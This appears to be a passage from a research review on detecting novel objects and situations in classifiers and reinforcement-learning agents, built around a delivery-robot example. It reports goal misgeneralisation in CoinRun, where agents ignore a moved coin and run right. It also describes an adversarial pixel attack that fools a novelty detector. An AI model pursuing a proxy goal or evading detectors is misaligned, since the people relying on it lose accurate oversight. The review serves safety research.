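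In the same example, the score can miss a new combination of familiar features. If training included walls and wet floors separately but never together, and both networks simply add up their inputs, g will also match f on the combination, and the score will stay at zero. Real networks are more complex, so their outputs may well differ on the combination, but this is not guaranteed. A cable whose edges and colours resemble those of door frames and shadows could get a low score for the same reason.

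### Missing features and new ones

A classifier's top logit is a weighted sum of features, ℓ_k = Σ_j w_kj z_j, where z_j is the activity of feature j and w_kj is its weight for category k. An unfamiliar object usually lowers this sum, so the maximum logit works as a novelty score. According to the familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, the sum falls because the features of known objects are missing, and the classifier doesn't detect the features that make the object new.

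Suppose a classifier recognises chairs by three features, a seat, a back and a thin leg, each with a weight of 3. A chair activates all three at strength 1, so its logit is 9. A cable on its own activates only the thin-leg feature, so the logit is 3. A detector that flags any input with a top logit below 5 would flag the cable. But if the cable is beside a chair, the chair still activates all three features, so the top logit stays at 9 and the detector doesn't flag the cable.

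This is the normal case for the delivery robot, because a cable in a corridor always appears with familiar walls and floor. If the walls and floor are enough for a high logit for driving forward, the cable doesn't remove any of the familiar features that support it.

An experiment by the researchers who proposed the hypothesis supports it. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and tested it on seven others. To find the features that depended on the object rather than the background, they blurred the object and recorded which features changed. For the new kinds of object, nearly all the variation in the novelty score came from features that normally count as evidence for a known category, and almost none came from features whose presence counts against one.

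They also predicted that hiding a familiar object would make it look new. The usual measure of novelty detection is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen new item gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hiding the known objects by blurring them lowered AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540, so the detector could hardly tell them from new ones.

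Their third test bears directly on goal-independent representations. They trained one classifier on ten categories and another on the same ten plus 80 more. Both novelty scores used only the original ten logits. The extra categories raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, although the ten-way task did not require them. New objects still activated fewer features than known ones, so the score still worked by detecting missing familiarity, and the richer training made it more accurate.

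The claim that a familiar object masks a new one, as with the chair and the cable beside it, has weaker support than the rest. It rests on the argument about sums, because the blurring experiment left out images with several objects. One proposed fix is to find the objects in an image first and score each separately. That would help with the cable, provided the object finder marks it as an object.

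Enevoldsen and colleagues tested a related prediction, that an attacker could easily hide a new object by raising some logit. They used a classifier with 20 known categories and images from 180 others, which the maximum logit distinguished from known images with an AUROC of 0.83. They then changed the pixels slightly, in the directions that most increased the maximum logit. Altering only the new images cut AUROC to 0.12 with a single step and to 0.01 with repeated small steps, so almost every new image scored as more familiar than the known ones. When they altered all the images, the scores of known and new images rose together and the ranking stayed largely the same. The experiment covers one dataset and one type of network, and it involves deliberate changes that an ordinary hazard, such as a cable in a corridor, would not have. But it confirms that small changes to an image can make a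 familiar feature appear.

Resemblance can have the same effect without an attacker. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new categories so similar to known ones that a classifier confidently mistakes them for the known ones. A flat cable that looks like a tile joint is an example.

### Looking for what the score ignores

If missing familiarity is only a side effect of novelty, a detector might do better by looking for what the network fails to account for. Sivaprasad and Fritz build such a detector and add its score to an ordinary distance score:

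A(x) = F(x) + w · G(x).

F(x) is the sum of the distances from the image's representation to its two nearest neighbours among the normal training images, and w balances the two parts. G(x) measures how much of the image the network leaves unexplained. To compute it they use a B-cos network, a type of network whose whole calculation for a given image reduces to a single linear operation. The weights of that operation, θ(x), show which parts of the input produced the output, and training pushes them to line up with those parts. The unexplained part is

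G(x) = 1 − cos(θ(x), x),

where the cosine is 1 if the weights and the input point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An object that contributes nothing to the output lowers the cosine and raises the score, even if everything familiar is still in the picture. For subtler anomalies, such as a wolf among dogs, they apply the formula to the activity of a later layer and not to the pixels.

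Their hardest test of similar categories treated each of ten categories in turn as normal and its closest match from another dataset as the anomaly. Adding G raised the result from 0.78 to 0.91 for dogs against wolves and from 0.87 to 0.96 for birds against kangaroos, but the result for trucks against pick-up trucks stayed at 0.83. Across all ten, the average of the printed figures rose from about 0.89 to 0.92.

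The gains over the best earlier familiarity-based method were smaller. AUROC rose from 0.894 to 0.911 on the similar categories and from 0.864 to 0.893 on a set of industrial products with defects, but fell slightly on cars, from 0.908 to 0.905. A specialised method reached 0.991 on the industrial products. Sivaprasad and Fritz also report about 40% fewer errors on three datasets, but they call these errors missed anomalies in one place and false alarms in another. They also chose the alarm thresholds using the right answers, which a deployed system would not have.

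Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, instead propose that the information is lost in the final layer, where the network multiplies each feature by a weight before adding up the results. According to their attenuation hypothesis, training keeps a chair distinct from other categories by giving small weights to features that matter only for those others. This helps accuracy on known categories, but it also suppresses features that could reveal a new object, although they are still present just before the multiplication.

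Suppose the chair example has a fourth feature, "long dark curve", which the network learned for some other category and which has a weight of only 0.1 for chairs. A chair alone has the features F = (1, 1, 1, 0), and a chair with a cable beside it has F = (1, 1, 1, 4). The cable raises the chair logit from 9 to 9.4, so the scene looks slightly more familiar. The weighted features H, which are F multiplied item by item by the weights, change from (3, 3, 3, 0) to (3, 3, 3, 0.4), and the cosine between these two lists is 0.997. But the cosine between the unweighted lists is only 0.40.

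COSTARR joins both lists into one, C = (F, H), and compares it with the average list μ for correctly classified training images of the category with the highest logit. The score is

S(x) = λ · ½(1 + cos(C, μ)),

where λ is the top logit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. High values mean familiar. In the example, treating the lone chair as the average, the similarity falls from 1 to about 0.90 when the cable appears, while the logit alone moves the wrong way.

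To illustrate the method, Rabinowitz and colleagues take one of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Known images of that category had an average top logit of 8.959, and the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to it averaged 8.143. The two groups' average COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369, a much clearer gap. One category chosen for illustration is weak evidence, but they also report statistically significant improvements with five network architectures and several collections of unknown images.

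The two accounts are compatible, since the familiarity hypothesis describes how existing scores behave and the attenuation hypothesis offers a reason. They affect how to interpret the overall size of the activity. Work on familiarity found that new objects produce weaker activity, while the leading method before COSTARR was based on the assumption that they produce stronger activity. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that neither pattern holds in general and that the difference varies by category, so they compare each image with the average for its own category.

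COSTARR may help a robot less than a classifier because it relies on features the network learned for other categories. Many features are useful for telling 1,000 categories apart, and every one that is faint for chairs is strong for something else. Fewer are useful for choosing among a policy's three actions, so training is less likely to produce them. COSTARR can recover a feature that the last layer suppresses, but not one that the network never formed or that an earlier layer removed.

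### Comparing a prediction with what happens

An agent acts, so it can also check whether its actions have the usual effects. A dynamics model f predicts the next state from the present state and action, and its error is ‖s_{t+1} − f(s_t, a_t)‖². Yamani and colleagues compute this error on the compressed states of their image-based agent and call it surprise. With several such models trained from different starting weights, the agent can instead measure how much their predictions differ, without knowing the outcome.

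Suppose three models all predict that the robot will move 0.5 metres, but a wheel slips and it moves only 0.2. The squared prediction error is 0.3² = 0.09, but the disagreement is zero. In an unfamiliar place, the models might predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 metres. Their disagreement, a standard deviation of about 0.24, gives a warning before the robot moves. Models trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction.

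High prediction error is ambiguous, because some familiar events are simply hard to predict. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, try to remove this ambiguity with a detector called ACTI. It uses a forward model q_f, which gives the probability of the next state, and a reverse model q_r, which gives the probability of the earlier state given the later one and the action. The raw signal is

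i_t = log q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t).

If a familiar event is hard to predict in both directions, both terms should fall and their difference should stay near its usual value. ACTI then computes how far i_t lies from its average at that timestep in ordinary runs, divides by the usual spread, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. A high score means that the relation between the two predictions is unusual, not that the robot has done something it can't undo.

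Mittag and colleagues tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments, including a moon lander, several walking bodies and a simple version of the game Breakout, with ten separately trained policies in each. Their main comparison used four kinds of fault that they could apply in every environment: noisy sensors, sensor readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in all readings, and a motor that sticks. The results below are averages over the six environments. PEDM, the strongest earlier method, draws several predictions from a group of models and takes the smallest error.

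| Detector | AUROC | Steps until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average state (scaled by the usual variation) | 0.827 | 53.1 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.861 | 30.7 |
| Disagreement between dynamics models | 0.864 | 27.1 |
| Error of one dynamics model | 0.911 | 11.8 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 12.5 |
| ACTI | 0.958 | 11.1 |

ACTI's advantage over PEDM was largest for the weakest faults, where ACTI had an AUROC of 0.923 and PEDM 0.827. ACTI also scored each step about 127 times faster. But the reverse model was unnecessary, because a version with only the forward model and the same averaging and timestep correction had an AUROC that did not differ significantly from ACTI's. This version also raised the alarm about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend it. For faults of medium severity, averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 to AUROC and correcting for the timestep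 added 0.009. Including the action in the models added 0.010 across all severity levels.

A detector's score often drifts upwards during an ordinary run, so engineers who compare scores from before and after a fault can mistake the drift for detection. Some older results may have this problem. Mittag and colleagues avoided it by comparing each faulty run with a fault-free twin at the same timestep. When they instead labelled the later part of fault-free runs as faulty, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find a fault that wasn't there. In earlier work with the moon lander, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 under the stricter comparison.

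All four faults affect the agent's own sensors and motors, and none involves a new object in its surroundings. ACTI was much weaker when the fault delayed observations by a few steps, with an AUROC of about 0.68 in two environments, because each delayed observation looks normal by itself. An exposed cable may be harder still for this kind of detector. Until a wheel touches the cable, the robot moves as its dynamics model predicts, and if the encoder has dropped the cable from the compressed states the model uses, neither the prediction nor the outcome will include it.

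## Experiments with trained agents in unseen situations

Researchers have often used the video game CoinRun to study agents whose surroundings change while their sensors and motors stay the same. In the game, a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over gaps and enemies, and collects a coin. A program generates a new level each time, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

### A coin in the wrong place

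Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin always stood at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This is the standard example of goal misgeneralisation. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and in the new levels the agents behaved as if the goal were to go right.

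An agent that only goes right will still hit some coins by accident, so its score should be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found in *CoinRun* that a standard agent reached the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. Their baseline, a simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving diagonally down and right, reached it in 55.50%. They think the 3.63-point difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. In one of their examples, the trained agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

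Several of these researchers worked for Aligned AI, which was testing its own proprietary method. The method compared images from the new levels with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate goals, the coin and the right-hand end of the level. After a person picked the coin and the agent was trained further towards it, the agent reached the coin in 71.70% of levels. So the images contained enough information to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, although the standard agent made little use of it.

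Langosco and colleagues had used a different baseline, which is better suited to testing whether the coin affects behaviour at all. They computed how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible to it. Such an agent dodges monsters as well as the real one does, so any difference between the two should come from seeing the coin. Even agents that had trained only with the coin at the far right ran past it less often than they would have if it were invisible. Seeing the coin therefore seems to have had a small effect on them.

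A toy calculation helps show why it might be small. Suppose a network estimates the value of a situation as

V = w_wall · x_wall + w_coin · x_coin,

and the wall fills more of the image than the coin, so that x_wall = 4 and x_coin = 1 when they are in view. In training they always appear together, and the correct value is then 10. Any weights with 4·w_wall + w_coin = 10 fit perfectly. If both weights start at zero, training changes each in proportion to its input, so w_wall stays four times as large as w_coin. Training therefore ends with w_wall ≈ 2.35 and w_coin ≈ 0.59. A wall without a coin now has an estimated value of 9.4, and a coin without a wall has one of 0.6.

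If the coin is elsewhere in a few training levels, these weights produce errors, and only w_coin = 10 and w_wall = 0 fit every level. Real networks are far more complex, but Langosco and colleagues similarly found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

The researchers' measurements of value also match the toy example. An agent trained with PPO has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value. The researchers compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

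The actor seems to have depended on something different from the critic. The critic's estimate was highest just before the end wall, which fits a goal of reaching the wall. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it did so in all 114 cases and kept going right, so the actor's behaviour fits a goal of going right. A detector that reads only the actor or only the critic could therefore miss a change that affects the other.

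### Asking for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether novelty scores could prevent this failure. The researchers trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on the levels with moved coins, and the expert chose that agent's next action whenever its novelty score crossed a threshold. They set the thresholds from scores recorded in ordinary levels, tested every method on 1,000 generated levels, and compared methods that used the expert equally often.

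Five of the scores came from the agent's action probabilities: the highest probability, the highest logit, the probability and the logit of the action it took, and the entropy. The agent did better with each of the five than with no help, even when it asked very rarely, and none of the five was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, where the coin would have been in training, and seldom when it reached the coin. A delivery robot that behaved this way might drive over the cable and then ask for help at the end of the corridor.

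Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, the detector that measures distance from a central point. One version used the raw image and the other used the agent's penultimate layer. The image version did only slightly better than the action-based scores, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. The penultimate-layer version did clearly better and requested help throughout the level, but the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

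No method beat asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, which did significantly better than the five action-based scores and about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests help because many of them come early. If a level takes 100 steps, the coin is at step 50, and the agent may ask ten times, random requests will get it about five of the expert's actions before the coin. An agent that saves all ten requests for the wall will get none before the coin. Since an agent can improve its game score without detecting anything, a better score doesn't show that a detector responded to the coin.

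To see how much help-seeking could improve, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train two helpers on the test levels themselves, with access to the expert. At each step, a helper chose whether the agent or the expert would act. One helper received the raw image and the other received the agent's penultimate layer. Both did far better than every other method and also beat the expert playing alone, but they asked for help at different times.

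| What the helper received | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's penultimate layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that received the raw image consistently asked the expert for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The helper that received the agent's features tended to ask near ledges, whether or not a coin was there. The coin was on a ledge in a sizable share of its training levels, so letting the expert handle ledges was a good way to reach coins without detecting them.

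### Whether the agent represented the coin

Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, and that PPO fails to capture parts of the world that aren't immediately relevant to reward. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because the helper could have failed to use a coin signal that a probe would find easily. The helper's reward depended on the agent getting the coin, and asking near ledges already worked very well, so also learning to read the coin would have added little reward.

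The helper with the raw image learned to use the coin from the same rewards, which supports their inference. This suggests that the coin was harder to extract from the agent's features than from the pixels. But a signal can be present and still be hard to extract because it is faint or mixed with other signals.

The request rates are also inconclusive. The helper with the agent's features asked less than half as often with the coin present as with it absent, so something in those features must have varied with the coin. That could be the coin itself, the agent's position or the number of ledges nearby. The invisible-coin baseline from 2021 adds to the doubt, since those agents were trained in much the same way and seem to have reacted slightly to the coin.

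A direct test would copy images of the new levels and erase only the coin, leaving the ledges and the agent's position unchanged. Researchers could then fit a simple probe to the penultimate layer to tell the originals from the copies. If the probe's recovery were near zero on levels not used to fit it, that would show only that a simple probe could not detect the coin from that layer. Repeating the test at every layer would show where the information fades. Trinh and colleagues did not do this, and the penultimate layer is the most likely to have lost information that the agent doesn't need for choosing actions.

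Earlier layers can contain more information than later ones. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) examined a CoinRun network with five convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters. The researchers had trained it with PPO for about two billion steps, with the coin always at the end of the level. They recorded its activity on a few thousand game images and looked for recurring patterns. In the third layer, they found patterns that corresponded to coins, buzzsaws (stationary traps), moving enemies, walls and the ends of platforms. They also calculated how each pattern contributed to the network's estimate of its chance of finishing the level, and found that coins were among the objects that affected this estimate.

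For two of the hazards, the researchers tested causation as well as correlation. They edited the network's weights by hand to make it blind to buzzsaws and tested it on 10,000 levels. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised the share lost to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. When the researchers instead made buzzsaws invisible in the image, the unedited network lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edit must not have removed every way the network detected buzzsaws.

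The evidence about coins is weaker, because Hilton and colleagues report no such edit for them. One of the network's mistakes also suggests that its coin pattern may have depended on the wall. The estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall. If the pattern responded to coins beside walls, a coin in the open might activate it less.

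Hilton and colleagues' network also differed from the one Trinh and colleagues used, and it played a slightly different version of the game, so Trinh's agent may not have had a coin pattern. But the finding is evidence against the general claim that agents trained with PPO don't represent an object like the coin when its position never varies. Hilton and colleagues found the last layers hard to decipher, with patterns that seemed to mix objects together. The coin could therefore be distinct in the third layer but hard to find in the penultimate one. If so, a detector attached to the third layer might flag a moved coin that the latent version of Deep SVDD missed.

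Hilton and colleagues suspect that these object patterns formed because the arrangement of objects varied between training levels, an explanation they call the diversity hypothesis. To test it, they trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's main patterns made sense. The share rose from about 20% with 100 levels to about 84% with 100,000, averaged over both judges and two training runs. With only 100 levels, the patterns often focused on irrelevant background objects. The judges could partly guess how many levels a network had trained on. The researchers still describe the hypothesis as highly unproven, but it fits the finding that varying the coin's position in a few levels made agents pursue the coin.

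The comparison between the coin and an exposed cable is also limited because the coin was neither new to the agent nor a hazard. The agent saw coins throughout training, which could have shaped its response to them, and the new levels only put them in unfamiliar places. The real hazards in CoinRun were present from the start and could end a level without reward, and the editing experiment shows that the network detected them. The game therefore provides good evidence that an agent represents dangers that reduced its reward in training, but very little evidence about dangers it has never met.

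### Nineteen more environments

Some of the same researchers repeated the help-seeking test on a larger scale in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which introduced YRC-Bench, a set of 19 environments. Three are simple grid worlds, 11 are video games including CoinRun, and five involve a simulated robot arm that follows verbal instructions. In each, a novice agent masters one set of conditions and then faces another, where it can ask an expert for help, with a penalty for asking. They compared 23 methods of deciding when to ask, most of which had no access to the expert or the new conditions beforehand.

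No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random again outperformed more sophisticated methods in several of them. In the earlier experiment, CoinRun with a moved coin, Deep SVDD had beaten scores based on the action probabilities, but here scores based on the novice's outputs were significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. The researchers ran Deep SVDD with its default settings, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

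The changed conditions also differ. The CoinRun environment in YRC-Bench moves the agent from easy levels to hard ones but doesn't separate the coin from the end wall. A harder jump may well make an agent less certain about its actions, but running past a coin may not. So the results don't show whether the agents in these environments would notice an object in the wrong place.

Like Trinh and colleagues, Danesh and colleagues trained helpers on the test conditions. They report that in 15 of the 19 environments, helpers that received the raw observation tended to do better than those that received only the novice's internal features or outputs. The advantage was clearer in the video games and robot tasks than in the grid worlds, where the observation is already a short symbolic description. They suggest that a novice trained only to work alone doesn't acquire uncertainty information that a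 helper can easily extract.

But the robot tasks also show that a novice's outputs can contain more information than an ordinary novelty score captures. These tasks are the closest to the cable case, because their test conditions include object shapes and colours absent from training. In a task that involved packing pairs of objects into boxes, a trained helper that saw only the novice's action probabilities scored 0.83. The best method without access to the test conditions also used the novice's outputs, but it scored 0.73. Evidently, a fixed rule such as "ask when the highest probability is low" didn't extract all the useful information about when to ask. A designer can't simply train a better rule for unknown hazards, because the trained helper needed practice with the conditions that were supposed to be new.

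One of the grid worlds contains an actual danger, a strip of lava with a gap through it. The novice trains on a small version and then moves to a larger one. In this world, a Deep SVDD detector that used the novice's internal features and action probabilities performed nearly as well as the trained helpers, as did a score based on the margin between the novice's two most probable actions. The researchers attribute this to a clean separation between confident moves and uncertain ones near the lava. But lava had been fatal throughout training, which gave the novice a strong incentive to represent it.

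### Which features carry over

An agent may also treat an unfamiliar object as a familiar one, and its response then depends on which features it learned to use. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials in which the red line blocked the way, so it seems to have preferred colour over shape.

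*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) attributes the agent's choice of a yellow gem over a red line to the way it receives colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow consists of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either of those grids. On a black background, a red line doesn't show up in the green grid, so an agent that relies on that grid detects only the yellow gem and goes to it.

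To test this, they built a simpler maze and trained over 1,000 agents, often varying only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. In the first batch of 100, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the line was green instead, many of the same agents chose it over the gem. With plain black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the gem over the red line (R² = 0.56).

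Which grid an agent relies on appears to be arbitrary, since either can be used to find yellow lines. The agents could all earn the same reward in training, and the difference between them appeared only when they encountered a new object. Suppose a company trained two delivery robots by the same procedure to follow yellow floor markings, and one came to rely on red and the other on green. Only the first would detect a pure red cable on a black floor. Real cables and floors are seldom such pure colours, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek raise a similar doubt about their own result.

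Varying the seed also produced rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An engineer who tested only a handful of agents would probably have missed it.

More recently, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite tendency, with shape influencing agents' choices more than colour did on average. The agents learned to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes. Of the 108 agents, each with a different training history, 12 trained on one goal and 96 trained on one goal and then another. The researchers then placed every agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that had never appeared in training.

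Brown and Young used different colours, mazes and networks from the yellow-line experiments, and any of these could explain why the results differ. They also trained only one agent for each history. Since a change of seed can reverse a preference, their averages are more reliable than the result for any one history. Together, the studies support neither a rule that agents generalise by shape nor a rule that they generalise by colour.

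Brown and Young also tested whether the agents' choices were consistent. They gave each object a score, separately for every agent, and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score_A − score_B))).

If A scores 1 point more than B, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, where guessing would give 50%. So even in unfamiliar combinations, the agents pursued some objects over others in an orderly way that training had never rewarded. This is a bad sign for a novelty detector, because an agent may approach an unfamiliar and dangerous object as steadily as it approaches its goal.

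Training history also mattered. After a second stage of training with a new goal, agents still tended to pursue objects that shared features with the first goal. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the cross shape, the agents valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the new one. The wall and the coin in the toy calculation compete in a similar way. Once a network predicts reward well from one feature, the remaining errors are small, so it learns little about other features. A robot that already avoids obstacles by their height might therefore learn little about their colour, even if colour would later be the only sign of a live cable.

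Agents trained on a greater variety of features also pursued a greater variety of objects. More varied training gave them more ways to respond to something new, but they responded by going towards it. All the objects in these mazes were harmless, and the agents had never had a reason to avoid one.

### Language-model agents in altered terminals

Agents built on large language models begin with much broader knowledge than a maze agent. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested seven of them on tasks done by typing commands into a terminal. For each task, an automated procedure examined a successful attempt, identified a condition it had relied on, and changed that condition. For example, if an agent had saved its results in a folder, the procedure might make that folder read-only. Other changes affected what the agent could observe, which actions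 it could take or how the system responded. The instructions and the test of success stayed the same, and nobody told the agent about the change.

The procedure kept a change only if the original solution failed on the altered task, an adapted solution worked, and a strong model, GPT-5.5, solved the altered task at least once. The largest of the three test sets contained 140 pairs of original and altered tasks, and each model attempted every task five times.

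| Model | Success on original tasks | Success on altered tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

Average success fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the altered ones. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always adapt better. GPT-5.4-mini was slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but nearly 13 points worse on the altered ones. On the two other test sets, which contained different kinds of terminal task, average success fell by 26.0 and 16.5 points.

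Across the three sets, the agents came into contact with the altered part of the system in between 90.7% and 99.0% of attempts. Singh and colleagues then used a language model to judge, step by step, whether an agent had recognised that something was different, worked out what it was, and revised its approach. GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of attempts and changed its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. The weaker agents more often repeated an approach that had already failed.

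The judge was based on GPT-5.5, so it may have recognised that model's reasoning more readily than another's. The two models' success rates, 74.5% and 35.5%, don't depend on the judge and differ in the same direction. When the researchers described the exact change in the instructions, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the success they had lost. Even with this description, they still failed some tasks that they could solve in the original environment.

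These results show that noticing a change and responding well to it are separate abilities, at least when the change obstructs the task. All the changes tested did so, because the selection procedure would have discarded any change that left the usual commands working, even if running them now deleted someone else's files. A read-only folder produces an error that the agent must deal with before it can finish, whereas an exposed cable may produce no such error until the robot touches it.

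Practice in altered environments improved success on altered tasks. Singh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning on 8,000 unaltered tasks. Its success on unaltered tasks rose from 36.3% to 56.9%, but its success on altered tasks rose only from 7.1% to 11.1%. When altered tasks made up half of the 8,000, success on new altered tasks reached 27.6% and success on unaltered tasks hardly changed. The benefit was much smaller on a second, harder set of tasks, where the same mixture raised success on altered tasks from 2.7% to 4.1%, and pairing each training task with an altered version raised it to 5.0%.

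## What categories that do not depend on a goal add

Practice on altered tasks helped Qwen3-8B, but nobody can prepare a delivery robot this way for a hazard nobody has thought of. To respond sensibly to its first exposed cable, the robot would have to build a response from what it already represents. Philosophers of mind have long argued about which internal states an agent can use this way, and the answer depends largely on how closely a state is tied to one particular action.

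### Describing and commanding at once

When an ant detects oleic acid, which decaying corpses give off, it carries the corpse out of the nest. It seems to have no state for "there is a corpse here" that is separate from the urge to remove the corpse. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a short commentary on the philosopher Kim Sterelny's book *Thought in a Hostile World*, uses the ant as an example of this. The ant's internal state leads only to removing the corpse, even if moving the food away from it would sometimes be better.

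Philosophers distinguish descriptive content, which is about how things are and can be true or false, from directive content, which is about what to do and can be carried out or not. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) explains that Ruth Millikan's "pushmi-pullyu representations" have both kinds of content. Andy Clark's "action-oriented representations" are similar. *Action-Oriented Representation* (Mandik, 2005) defines them as representations whose contents include commands for certain behaviours. If the robot's moisture sensor triggers a state that only ever slows the wheels, that state's content is roughly "wet, so slow down".

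Sterelny contrasts such states with decoupled representations, which track something in the world but are not tied to any particular behaviour. He calls true beliefs of this kind a "fuel for success" because they are useful for many actions. A robot with a decoupled representation of a wet floor could slow down, but it could also choose another corridor, wait for the floor to dry or alert a cleaner.

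Decoupling is different from reliable detection. The ant relies on one chemical, but an animal could in principle also form a decoupled belief from a single cue. Sterelny thinks this is unlikely to evolve, because a belief that guides many actions needs to be more accurate than one cue allows. If the robot identified cables by their dark colour alone, each shadow it mistook for a cable could spoil every plan that depended on where the cables were.

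### Responses never practised

The main argument for decoupled states is that an agent can recombine them. Suppose the robot has learned to slow down on wet floor, and then encounters a live cable lying in a puddle. The safe response is to stop before the water, but the robot has never practised this, so training has not linked any of its states to stopping there. It would have to work out the response from several facts, such as that the floor ahead is wet, that water conducts electricity and that stopping here keeps the wheels dry. If its wet-floor state can only slow the wheels, no planning process can use that state as one of those facts.

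*Decoupled Representation* makes the same point about practical reasoning, which connects actions to goals through beliefs of the form "if I do B, I can achieve G". An agent cannot hold such a belief if each of its descriptions comes with a fixed command.

The argument is sound if "decoupled" means that more than one process can use the state. But that depends on the network's connections, so a probe can't establish it. Researchers would have to change the state and see whether several kinds of behaviour change with it.

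An agent can also be flexible in how it brings about an outcome. Ward argues that a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex can produce grasping with different fingers and from different starting positions. A person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. A motor neuron in the spine that only makes a muscle contract is, on this view, a trigger rather than a representation.

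A state tied to one goal can also produce new responses, which weakens the claim that only descriptions independent of a goal allow them. A robot with a flexible "keep away from that" state might brake, steer or reverse near a cable, depending on the space available, even if it had never made that movement near such an object. But the state would only help the robot keep its own wheels off the cable, and would not help it warn a person walking towards the cable.

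Counting an agent's possible responses is also a poor test of decoupling. Sterelny treats decoupled representation as an extreme case of having many possible responses to what one detects. *Decoupled Representation* objects that an animal could use only immediate cues to choose among many responses, or use a stored, general-purpose belief to make a yes-or-no decision.

### Doubts about action-oriented representation

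Part of the support for action-oriented states comes from Rodney Brooks's robots. Drayson's *What is action-oriented perception?* describes how such a robot can work. One layer of control moves it at random, another turns it when it hits an obstacle, and a third steers it towards red light. Each layer has its own sensors and produces one kind of behaviour, and the layers interact little beyond switching each other on and off.

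Clark and the philosopher Michael Wheeler accept that perception and action can be this closely coupled but still call the states between them representations. Drayson argues that Clark and Wheeler combine two separate claims. The first, about mechanism, is that the internal state connects directly to particular movements. The second, about content, is that the state presents the world in terms of possible actions, so that a climber sees a mountain as climbable. Neither claim follows from the other, and she finds no argument in their work that connects the two.

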